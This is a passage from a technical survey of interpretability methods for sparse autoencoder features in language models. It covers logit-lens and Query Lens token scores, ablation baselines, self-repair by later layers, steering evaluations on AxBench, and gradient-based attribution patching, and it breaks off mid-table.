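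As a check, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of each sampled feature to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed closely with the thresholds (average Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the sample contained only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so it left out borderline cases. Llama also saw the same token lists, so its agreement is evidence that the lists are coherent, not that the features affect those tokens.

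### What normalising a single feature changes

Normalising a decoder direction on its own leaves its token ranking unchanged but can greatly change the entropy. A decoder direction of length one with 3,600 entries has an rms of 1/60, so normalising it multiplies its scores by 60. Before normalisation, scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 give three almost equal probabilities, with an entropy of 1.098 out of a maximum of 1.099. After normalisation, the scores are 6, 3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.21. A low top-100 entropy therefore describes a residual stream that contains only this feature, and the feature may shift the probabilities much less in a real stream.

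The encoder–embedding scores have no such normalisation. Their entropy thresholds are between 4.598 and 4.605 in all three models, which is almost the maximum, so tiny differences in entropy determine which features meet the criterion.

Liu and Deng argue in an appendix that normalising features individually preserves their ranking, but their evidence comes from attention scores, not token scores. They compared normalised and unnormalised scores in 128 attention heads of Gemma-2-9B and found average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.985. They did not compare either set of scores with those produced by the normalisation the model applies in context, because that would require running text through the model.

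### Input tokens and output tokens at different depths

The change in pass rates with depth is a more robust result than their average. In both Gemma models, the decoder–unembedding rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to over 50 per cent in the last layer. These profiles kept almost the same shape for every threshold between the 25th and 75th percentiles, with rank correlations of at least 0.95 with the original profiles.

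The encoder–embedding projection gives a similar U-shaped profile in Gemma but the opposite trend in Llama, where it is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Its profiles are more sensitive to the thresholds, with correlations as low as 0.72.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to tied embeddings, which Gemma has and Llama lacks. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors also tend to be similar in the Gemma SAEs, so a token that activates an early feature is likely to rank high in that feature's output list. Their cosine similarity averages about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B but drops to about 0.55 in early layers. The two vectors are less similar in Llama, where early features that respond to a particular token can be identified only from the encoder–embedding projection.

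GPT-2 Small also has tied embeddings, and Bloom and Lin found a feature in it whose top output tokens were girls' names, but which was most active on the second half of names that the tokenizer had split, such as the "ole" in "Carole". Its list of top tokens may partly describe the name the model has just read. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives a reason to expect many such cases in early layers. Among 3.9 million features from six models, those that respond to a single vocabulary item were concentrated in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and layers 0 to 4 of Gemma.

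### Does removing a feature affect its top token?

Liu and Deng tested whether the decoder–unembedding scores predict real effects, using up to 100 semantic features per layer in eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly, cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks, and set the activation to zero. They then measured the absolute change in the next-token logit of the feature's top-scoring token.

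Removing the semantic feature had a larger effect than removing a comparison feature in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The comparison feature failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length (within 5 per cent). The semantic feature's median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison feature. Even at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the semantic feature's median effect was 1.36 logits, so the early part of the U isn't just an artefact of shared matrices.

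The test clearly shows that the projection picks out tokens the feature can affect. It is less informative about whether semantic features matter more than others, because the comparison favours them in two ways. First, it always measures the semantic feature's own top token. Second, it matches the two features on the length of their decoder directions but not on their activations. The semantic feature is at its peak activation in a text chosen for it, while the other feature only has to be active. If all decoder directions have length one, matching on length does nothing to equalise the sizes of the vectors removed.

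Liu and Deng also measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which avoids the first problem. The median ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and was at most 0.005 for the others, but the difference in activations could still explain some of this gap.

The results also come from the text that activates the feature most strongly, so they may not hold for ordinary text, where the feature is usually less active and changes the odds far less. The test reports absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered its top token's logit.

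### Features that act through attention

A feature without a coherent token list can still influence predictions by changing where later layers attend. An attention layer computes a query for each position and compares it with the keys of the current and earlier positions to determine where to copy information from. Liu and Deng projected decoder directions into the queries and keys of the next layer and simulated how much each feature would attend to every other feature in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys received more than 95 per cent of its attention. This was true of 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B, 40 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

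These percentages also depend on the method, because a feature competes with thousands of others in the simulation, while only a small fraction of the dictionary is active in real text. But when Liu and Deng tested query specialists on real texts, removing one changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a matched feature did in at least 93 per cent of pairs. In Gemma and the later layers of Llama, features that failed the semantic criteria tended to have stronger attention scores than those that passed. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens could have the stronger scores.

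### Following a feature through later layers

Attention and MLP layers can each carry a feature's effect to tokens that its own scores don't predict. A feature early in the model has many such layers after it, and the logit lens leaves out all of their responses to it.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add these indirect effects to the scores. The response of an attention or MLP layer to a small change v in the residual stream is approximately J v, where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The total change after the layer is (I + J) v, where I is the identity matrix. After two layers it is

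(I + J₂)(I + J₁) v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

If two layers follow a feature, the change it makes to the residual stream can reach the end directly, through the first layer, through the second, or through both in turn. The logit lens counts only the direct path. Query Lens counts all of them by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the product of the matrices for all later layers, then applying the unembedding. A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the feature's encoder vector to the input embeddings to find the tokens that would activate the feature.

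For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens list included "SCP", "Haram" and "biologist", while the Query Lens list included "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo".

Lee and colleagues tested the output lists by setting features to fixed activations after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They calculated what share of the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking appeared in each method's top 25. To test the input lists, they collected the tokens on which each feature was most active and calculated what share of them each method had listed.

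| Model | Output tokens: logit lens | Output tokens: Query Lens | Input tokens: encoder and embedding only | Input tokens: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

Random lists would almost never overlap, so all of these methods find real information. Yet even Query Lens found only two to four of the 25 most promoted tokens on average. Its advantage over the logit lens on output tokens was small in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B, where the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The advantage was larger for features far from the output, but every method did worst on those features.

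Part of the difficulty is that Query Lens is a linear approximation whose slopes come from running the model on a reference input, not from the weights alone. If later layers respond differently in another context, its token list may no longer apply. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features have a consistent effect along a single direction across contexts. Features tied to static information, such as factual attributes, more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features associated with context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. Many features may therefore have no single token list that is right in every context.

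### Tuned and Jacobian lenses

Another way to account for later layers is to fit one map per layer on a collection of texts and reuse it. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a matrix A and a constant vector b so that A h + b approximates the final residual stream for a hidden state h from that layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, does not train its map but averages slopes:

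J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average J̄ covers many texts, source positions t, and target positions t′ at or after t. The lens multiplies a hidden state by J̄, normalises the result and applies the unembedding. Its top tokens reflect what the state tends to make the model output across contexts, including at later positions. Query Lens instead uses slopes from a reference input.

Both maps were designed for whole hidden states and can work poorly on a single decoder direction. In Lee and colleagues' test of output tokens, the tuned lens scored slightly below the plain logit lens on all four models. They suggest that the tuned lens generalises poorly because its map was trained on sums of many active features, which differ in size and structure from a single decoder direction. The constant b may make this worse because it adds the same scores to every feature's list.

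The Jacobian lens is also least accurate in early layers, where a correction is most needed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average slope is the best linear predictor of the averaged final states if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. Real hidden states aren't exactly Gaussian, and no linear map can reproduce the curvature of the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both causes grew with distance from the output. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the ordinary logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium.

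The top tokens a Jacobian lens gives also depend on the texts used to fit it, especially their language. He et al. fitted separate lenses on English and Chinese texts and applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 per cent. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, and English and German lenses on up to 87 per cent at one layer.

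For a Chinese prompt about the UK's capital, for example, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London in Chinese). The top token's language is therefore weak evidence of which language the model is working in. He et al. tested hidden states, but a decoder direction passes through the same fitted map, so its token list could also depend on the texts used to fit it.

### Replacing tokens with shared output features

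"London" and "伦敦" look like different answers in a list of tokens, although they mean the same thing. The opposite problem occurs with "bug", which has a single row in the unembedding matrix for both insects and software faults. Sparse Readout Prism, the method He and colleagues use to split logits exactly, addresses both problems by breaking each row into parts that several tokens can share:

u(t) = μ + Σ aₖ(t) qₖ + ρ(t)

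Here μ is the average row, qₖ is a learned output feature, aₖ(t) is its weight in the row for token t, and ρ(t) is the part of the row that the method does not reconstruct. In the main experiments, the TopK SAE learns the output features and uses at most 256 of them per row. Its training loss penalises errors in the rows and in the logit of the model's top token.

For a hidden state h after the final normalisation, output feature k contributes aₖ(t) × (h · qₖ) to the logit of token t. In the sentence about a programmer filing a bug, the features that most increase the logit of "bug" relative to "insect" concern software defects. In a sentence about insects, insect-related features contribute more to the logit of "bug". Using eight output features per sense, He and colleagues identified the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B with 90 per cent balanced accuracy. The figure was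 41 per cent when they shuffled the training labels.

He and colleagues count a reconstructed logit difference as covered if it has the right sign and an error of less than half the true value. Coverage ranged from 71.6 to 81.2 per cent across six models, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points higher than the best simpler method for each model. However, a reconstruction that captures most of the variance in the unembedding's rows can still change the model's predictions. When they replaced Gemma-4-E2B's unembedding with such a reconstruction, the top token stayed the same for only 33 per cent of hidden states.

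In the London example, the same output feature contributed most to the top token in both lenses. At that layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 51 per cent of prompts but had the same largest contributor for 75 per cent. So some disagreements between token lists are differences in wording more than in content. Across all tested layers, however, when the top tokens differed, the largest contributor matched in only 44 per cent of cases in Qwen and about 60 per cent in Ministral.

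The same formula works for any vector that reaches the unembedding, so a researcher could use it to split the scores of an SAE feature's decoder direction, though He and colleagues did not try this. They warn that two dictionaries of output features can reconstruct the same score but divide it differently among their features, so the split would depend on the dictionary used.

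## What happens to the next-token prediction when a feature is removed or amplified?

Scores computed from the weights show which tokens a feature could promote. To measure the feature's total effect, a researcher has to change its activation on real text and rerun the rest of the model. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or another baseline. Steering increases it, often far beyond the values it takes in ordinary text.

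### The ablation procedure

To ablate feature i, a researcher:

1. runs the model on a text and saves the output logits
2. encodes the activation vector x at the SAE's layer to find fᵢ
3. subtracts the feature's contribution, which gives x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ
4. runs the later layers again on x′
5. compares the new output with the saved one.

The subtraction starts from x, not from the SAE's reconstruction, so it keeps the error ε and the contributions of all other features. For a nonzero baseline f*, the edited vector is x′ = x + (f* − fᵢ)dᵢ. Setting f* equal to fᵢ should reproduce the original output exactly, which is a simple test of the code.

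If the researcher encodes x′ again, feature i may still be active. In a ReLU SAE with encoder vector wᵢ, its value falls from fᵢ to fᵢ × (1 − wᵢ · dᵢ), so a fifth of the activation remains if wᵢ · dᵢ is 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this because their encoder and decoder vectors were identical and had length one. They lowered x along the feature's direction only until the feature was no longer active. In other SAEs, subtracting a feature's decoder output and changing x until its encoder no longer activates are slightly different interventions.

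### Dropping the reconstruction error

Some experiments replace x with the SAE's reconstruction and then remove the feature from that. Comparing the result with the original model's output mixes the effect of removing the feature with the effect of omitting the reconstruction error. The second effect can be much larger. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by log(40/25), or 0.47 nats. If removing a feature raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, this comparison would show a rise of 0.48 nats.

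Keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error in both runs, with and without the feature, measures the feature's effect in the original model. Using the reconstruction alone in both runs is fairer than using it in only one, but it measures the effect in a worse model, where the logits start from different values and later layers may respond differently.

However, the reconstruction error ε can contain part of the feature's signal. An L1 penalty shrinks activations, so subtracting the feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ removes too little and leaves the rest in ε. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adjusted the activations of an L1 SAE to reconstruct its input as well as possible, which raised them by 22.5 per cent. Ablating a typical feature in that SAE would therefore leave about 18 per cent of its signal behind. The same adjustment lowered a TopK SAE's activations by only 0.05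 per cent.

### One position or every position

Suppose a feature is active on "Mary" near the start of a sentence, and the model has to predict "Mary" again at the end. The feature's activation is zero at the last position, so ablating it there changes nothing, even if attention carried its information forward. In its image experiments, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) subtracts a feature's contribution from every token, an approach that also works for text.

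*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that reading features only at the final position can miss the effects of removing them. Its probe, a simple predictor trained on activations, read only that position and often implied almost no change for zero-ablations that had a noticeable estimated effect. In 213 of 217 such cases, the feature was never active at the final position.

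Editing a feature at every position measures its combined effect across the text, but doesn't show which positions contributed. Ablating the feature at one position at a time shows this, although the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect because later layers are nonlinear.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 at the final token and adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit per unit of activation, and no later layer responds to it. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 3. If its average over similar prompts is 4, mean ablation lowers the logit by only 1. If its activation on a comparison prompt is 5, using that value lowers the logit by 0.5. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions:

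| Baseline | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of the feature being active at all |
| Mean | The effect of its activation differing from its average |
| Random draw from its other activations | The effect of its activation matching this particular text |
| Activation on a second text | The effect of the difference between the two texts, as far as this feature carries it |

Zero is a natural baseline for most SAE features because they are inactive at most tokens. Liu and Deng used it to test features' top-scoring tokens. The result of mean ablation depends on which tokens the average covers. If a feature is active at one token in a hundred and averages 4 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.04, so mean ablation is almost the same as setting it to zero. If the average covers only the tokens where the feature is active, mean ablation sets it to 4.

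Replacing a feature's activation with its mean or a random draw at every token also adds the feature where it was inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore ranks features with two kinds of resampling. One draws a new activation at every token, and the other draws non-zero activations only at tokens where the feature was already active.

To find features that represent a name, Cunningham and colleagues changed a name in sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", then copied feature activations from the changed sentence into the original at every position. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed to copy fewer features than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to bring the model's output equally close to its output for the changed sentence.

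This method assigns a score of zero to any feature that is equally active in both texts, however much it contributes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared pairs of inputs using SAEs with a total of 425,984 features across 26 layers. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of these features received a non-zero score in each example.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these baselines on one scale. They studied pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. If an activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, replacing a with v gives a dose of

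λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of −1 swaps in the partner's value, and a dose of 0 is halfway between them. If the activations are 6 and 2, setting the first to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond the partner's value. If they are 6 and 5, it is a dose of −11. Zero ablation can therefore be moderate for one pair and extreme for another. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and directions written by attention heads, but the formula works for any activation. For an SAE feature that is active on only one of the two prompts, a′ is zero, so setting the feature to zero swaps in the partner's value.

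The baseline can also change conclusions about what activates a feature. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, an independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and looked for the attention head that activates a feature responding to repeated text. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, but replacing that output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7 per cent. Under mean ablation, no head changed the feature's activation by more than about 14 per cent.

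A likely reason is that an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero, so the model had no training on such inputs. The two methods do sometimes agree. When the researcher ablated another head, a different feature fell by about 30 per cent under both. The experiment covered one model and one layer, and its effect sizes came from a single run.

### Early ablation results

When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature in 2023, the logit for "s" fell most. About 12,000 logits fell at least slightly, and the researchers left changes smaller than 0.1 off their chart to keep it readable. So many small changes make it hard to say how many tokens a feature affects.

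In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a measure that weights large changes more heavily. They removed one feature at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and recorded the change Δ in every token's logit, over 16 positions starting at the edited one. After subtracting the median change at each position, they calculated

share affected = (Σ|Δ|)² / (N × ΣΔ²)

where N is the number of recorded changes. If one of four logits changes, the share is 1/4. If all four change equally, it is 1. SAE features scored 10 to 14 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for single entries of the residual stream. Features are therefore much more selective than the residual stream's own coordinates. But 10 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens at each position, so few features act on only a handful of tokens.

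Kissane and colleagues tested whether a feature's effect fits its label. The feature, from the last attention layer of a two-layer model, activates when a token that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as a second "black" after "blackboard". They spliced the SAE into the model and, across 10 million tokens, removed the feature wherever it was active. Positions where the next token was "board" accounted for 82 per cent of the total increase in loss. The effect was therefore specific, though this percentage doesn't measure its size.

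The feature was inactive in the sentence "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", although the model confidently predicted "board". The feature became active when Kissane and colleagues added an earlier mention of a chalkboard. With that mention, the model has at least two ways to predict "board", so removing this feature alone might change the probability of "board" very little.

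### Why a small effect can hide a large contribution

An inactive feature contributes nothing, however well its decoder direction matches a concept, so it is worth checking that a feature was active before interpreting a small ablation effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* looked for features whose decoder directions matched known concepts, then ablated and amplified them. In a well-trained SAE, 9 per cent of the matched features were never active when their concept was present, compared with up to 77 per cent in a degraded SAE. In a small test on GPT-2 Small, with 83 concepts and one layer, 14 per cent of matched features had no causal effect.

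An active feature can also have a small ablation effect because other features carry the same information. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes several ways this overlap arises:

- Larger dictionaries often split a general feature into narrower versions of it.
- A general feature can stop being active in cases that a narrower feature covers.
- A feature can represent a frequent combination, such as "red triangle", instead of the colour and the shape separately.

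Overlap matters most when either feature alone is enough to produce the full effect in a later layer. Suppose two features respond to French text, and a later neuron adds 3 to the logit of "le" if at least one of them is active. When both are active, removing either one leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3. Someone who removed the features only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

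Removing features together can reveal such effects. Hoang and colleagues removed sets of features that they had linked to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Removing nine of these features from a TopK SAE at the final position reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequencies and strengths left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. This control matters because removing any large enough set of features will harm a model. Across SAEs and tasks, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

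In the forum experiment, the effect was spread across more features. Removing the five features most associated with copying repeated text lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1. Removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one point.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can offset part of an ablation's effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer's output increased another attention layer's effect. Late MLPs also tended to lower the probability of the most likely token, but they lowered it less when the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted that token.

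Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-410M, self-repair for the same head varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relationship to the results of ablation.

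Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all this. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the opposing response is already present in the unmodified model and weakens when ablation removes its input. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons that account for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer, "true" or "false". They then changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured the contributions of later neurons and attention-head directions.

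Between doses of 1 and −1, a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, and 68 had a slope γ that clearly differed from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning that the component pushed against the original signal, but less as the signal weakened. They fitted the lines at three doses and used them to predict the contributions at two other doses. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. A component that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend instead of a line.

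This is good evidence for a constant opposing response in these tasks. It could also explain some of the variation between tokens, because the size of the intervention varies in ordinary ablations. But Ahmad and colleagues tested one true-or-false task and the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, while Rushing and Nanda used general text. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked to rescaling by the final normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30 per cent for attention heads.

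None of these three studies ablated SAE features, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features show the same behaviour. If they do, a small total effect would still be correct, but it would not show that the feature's direct effect is small. Reporting the direct effect as well helps distinguish a feature that does nothing from one whose effect later layers cancel.

### Saturated outputs

When a token's probability is already close to one, the change in probability understates a feature's effect on the logit, and the change in accuracy can understate it even more. If the correct token leads the next one by 5 logits and a feature contributes 4 of them, removing the feature leaves the lead at 1 and the accuracy unchanged. If the researcher then removed a second feature that contributes only 1.5, the correct token would lose its lead, and the second feature would appear decisive. Logit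 differences avoid this problem because they change even when the top token stays the same.

### When direct and total effects have opposite signs

Suppose a feature directly adds 0.5 to the logit of "s", but a later layer responds to the feature by subtracting 0.8. The total effect is −0.3, so removing the feature raises the logit. The reverse happens when a feature slightly lowers a token's logit directly but activates later neurons that strongly promote it.

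The final normalisation can reverse the sign of a logit change on its own. Rushing and Nanda set the output of an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero. The correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had directly promoted that token. No later attention or MLP layer could have caused this, because the last attention layer and the last MLP run in parallel in this model.

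Removing a head can raise a token's logit even when the head was helping the model choose that token over its closest competitor. Suppose the token's logit is 15 above the vocabulary average, the head contributes 0.3 of this, and removing the head shrinks the residual stream so that the remaining logits grow by 3 per cent. The token's logit rises to 1.03 × 14.7 = 15.14 above the average. But if the token led its closest competitor by 2 and the head contributed 0.3 of that lead, the lead falls to 1.03 × 1.7 = 1.75.

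### Amplifying a feature

Steering uses the same equation as ablation, with a baseline f* above the feature's current activation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set

f* = fᵢ + s × a_max

where s is the steering factor and a_max is the activation of the most active feature. They pass the changed activations through the decoder and use the result in place of x, which drops the reconstruction error.

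Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that rank highest when the logit lens is applied to its decoder direction. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature promotes the listed tokens. They run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with a steering factor of 10, take the listed token that now ranks highest, and calculate

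P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without steering.

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both.

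A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had a high input score but an output score of almost zero. Its listed tokens were all versions of "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if each previous word had been "primary". The feature represented a word the model had read, and later layers predicted a word likely to follow it. A feature in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list had an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with this feature produced fluent text about a girl's hair, while stronger steering produced only the word "hair", repeated.

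To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered the models on 50 text openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the continuations. Without selecting features by score, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some improvement is expected because the score and the test use the same token list.

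AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the intended concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering without selection, as Arad and colleagues measured it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
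| SAE steering with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain from selecting features, which is true relative to the original AxBench results. Compared with their own unselected features, selection raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The selected features still scored about half as well as asking the model for the concept in the prompt.

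### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They used 90 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict feature activations from short descriptions, and how well the features steered on AxBench. They ranked the SAEs on each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

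The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was about 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with 520 or more active features per token.

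Wang and colleagues then proposed another way to choose features, Delta Token Confidence. It compares how concentrated the model's prediction is before and after amplifying a feature:

C = −(average log probability of the k most likely tokens)

ΔC = C with the feature amplified − C without it

Wang and colleagues used k = 1. If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51 and ΔC is −1.10, so a negative ΔC means the model has become more confident. They looked for features with a large ΔC in either direction. The method needs one ordinary run and one amplified run, but no list of expected tokens. It doesn't show which token became more likely, and the top token can differ between the two runs.

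| Model | No selection | Output score | Delta Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their method improves on the output score by an average of 52.52 per cent. This figure matches the difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection. Dividing their method's scores in the table by those for the output score gives improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent. The output score did better than their method for 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type. Some of their method's advantage may come from the selection procedure, because they tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

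Among features selected by Delta Token Confidence, Kendall's tau between interpretability and usefulness for steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A clear description of when a feature is active is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the feature will be for steering.

### Why large steering steps don't measure ordinary contributions

To calculate the output score, researchers increase a feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. The amplified feature is usually inactive in the neutral opening, so it ordinarily contributes nothing there. A high score shows what the feature can do when strongly amplified, but not how often or how strongly it affects predictions in normal text.

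Amplifying a feature strongly can also make it dominate the prediction, even if its usual influence is modest. If its effect on the logits stays proportional to its activation, its effect on the odds grows exponentially. A feature that triples the odds of "hair" against "head" at its usual activation would multiply them by about 59,000 at ten times that activation.

Later layers may not respond proportionally either. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were linear only between doses of 1 and −1, and levelled off beyond −1. Suppose each unit of a feature directly adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.6 per unit, but only for the first two units. One unit then raises the logit by 0.4, while ten units raise it by 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, or 0.88 per unit. The final normalisation instead lowers the effect per unit, because it limits the logits once the feature dominates the residual stream.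 A large step can therefore overstate or understate a feature's usual effect per unit.

A researcher can measure a feature's ordinary contribution by ablating it in texts where it is naturally active, or by changing its activation there by a few per cent and recording how fast the logit difference changes. If the logit difference does not change linearly with the activation, multiplying that rate by the activation will not give the ablation effect. Testing intermediate activations shows where the two diverge, but each one requires another run of the later layers for every feature, so researchers often estimate ablation effects from gradients instead.

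## How can the effects of all features be estimated at once?

Ablating features one at a time soon becomes impractical. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, one for the embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. On average, about 1,860 of the SAEs' features are active at each token. Ablating each active feature separately at every position of a six-token sentence would take about 11,000 runs, and 300 such sentences would take more than three million. By contrast, a single backward pass provides the gradients for every feature.

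### The first-order estimate

Let m be a measure of the output, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. Its gradient with respect to a feature's activation, ∂m/∂fᵢ, is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. If this rate were the same all the way from fᵢ to the baseline f*, ablation would change m by

(f* − fᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. Because the feature adds fᵢdᵢ to the activation vector x, the chain rule gives

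∂m/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓm · dᵢ

∇ₓm contains the slope of m with respect to each entry of x. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes ∇ₓm for all layers and positions in one backward pass. Estimating each feature's effect then takes only a dot product and a multiplication. A zero baseline requires one forward and one backward pass, and a baseline from a second text adds another forward pass.

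The estimate is exact if the effect is linear, as for the feature in the earlier example that adds 0.5 to a logit per unit of activation. If the SAE reconstructs the stream just before the final normalisation and the divisor is frozen, the estimated loss equals the feature's direct contribution c(i, t). If the SAE is at an earlier layer, the gradient also includes the feature's effects through later layers, so it estimates the total effect.

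Marks and colleagues point out that every feature's gradient will be zero if the code treats the error term ε as a function of the features. Since ε is x minus the reconstruction, an opposite change in ε cancels any change in the reconstruction. Holding ε constant while computing the features' gradients avoids this.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The first-order estimate can fail badly when the output levels off as the activation grows. Suppose a feature adds 4f / (1 + f) to a logit:

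| Activation f | Amount added to the logit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
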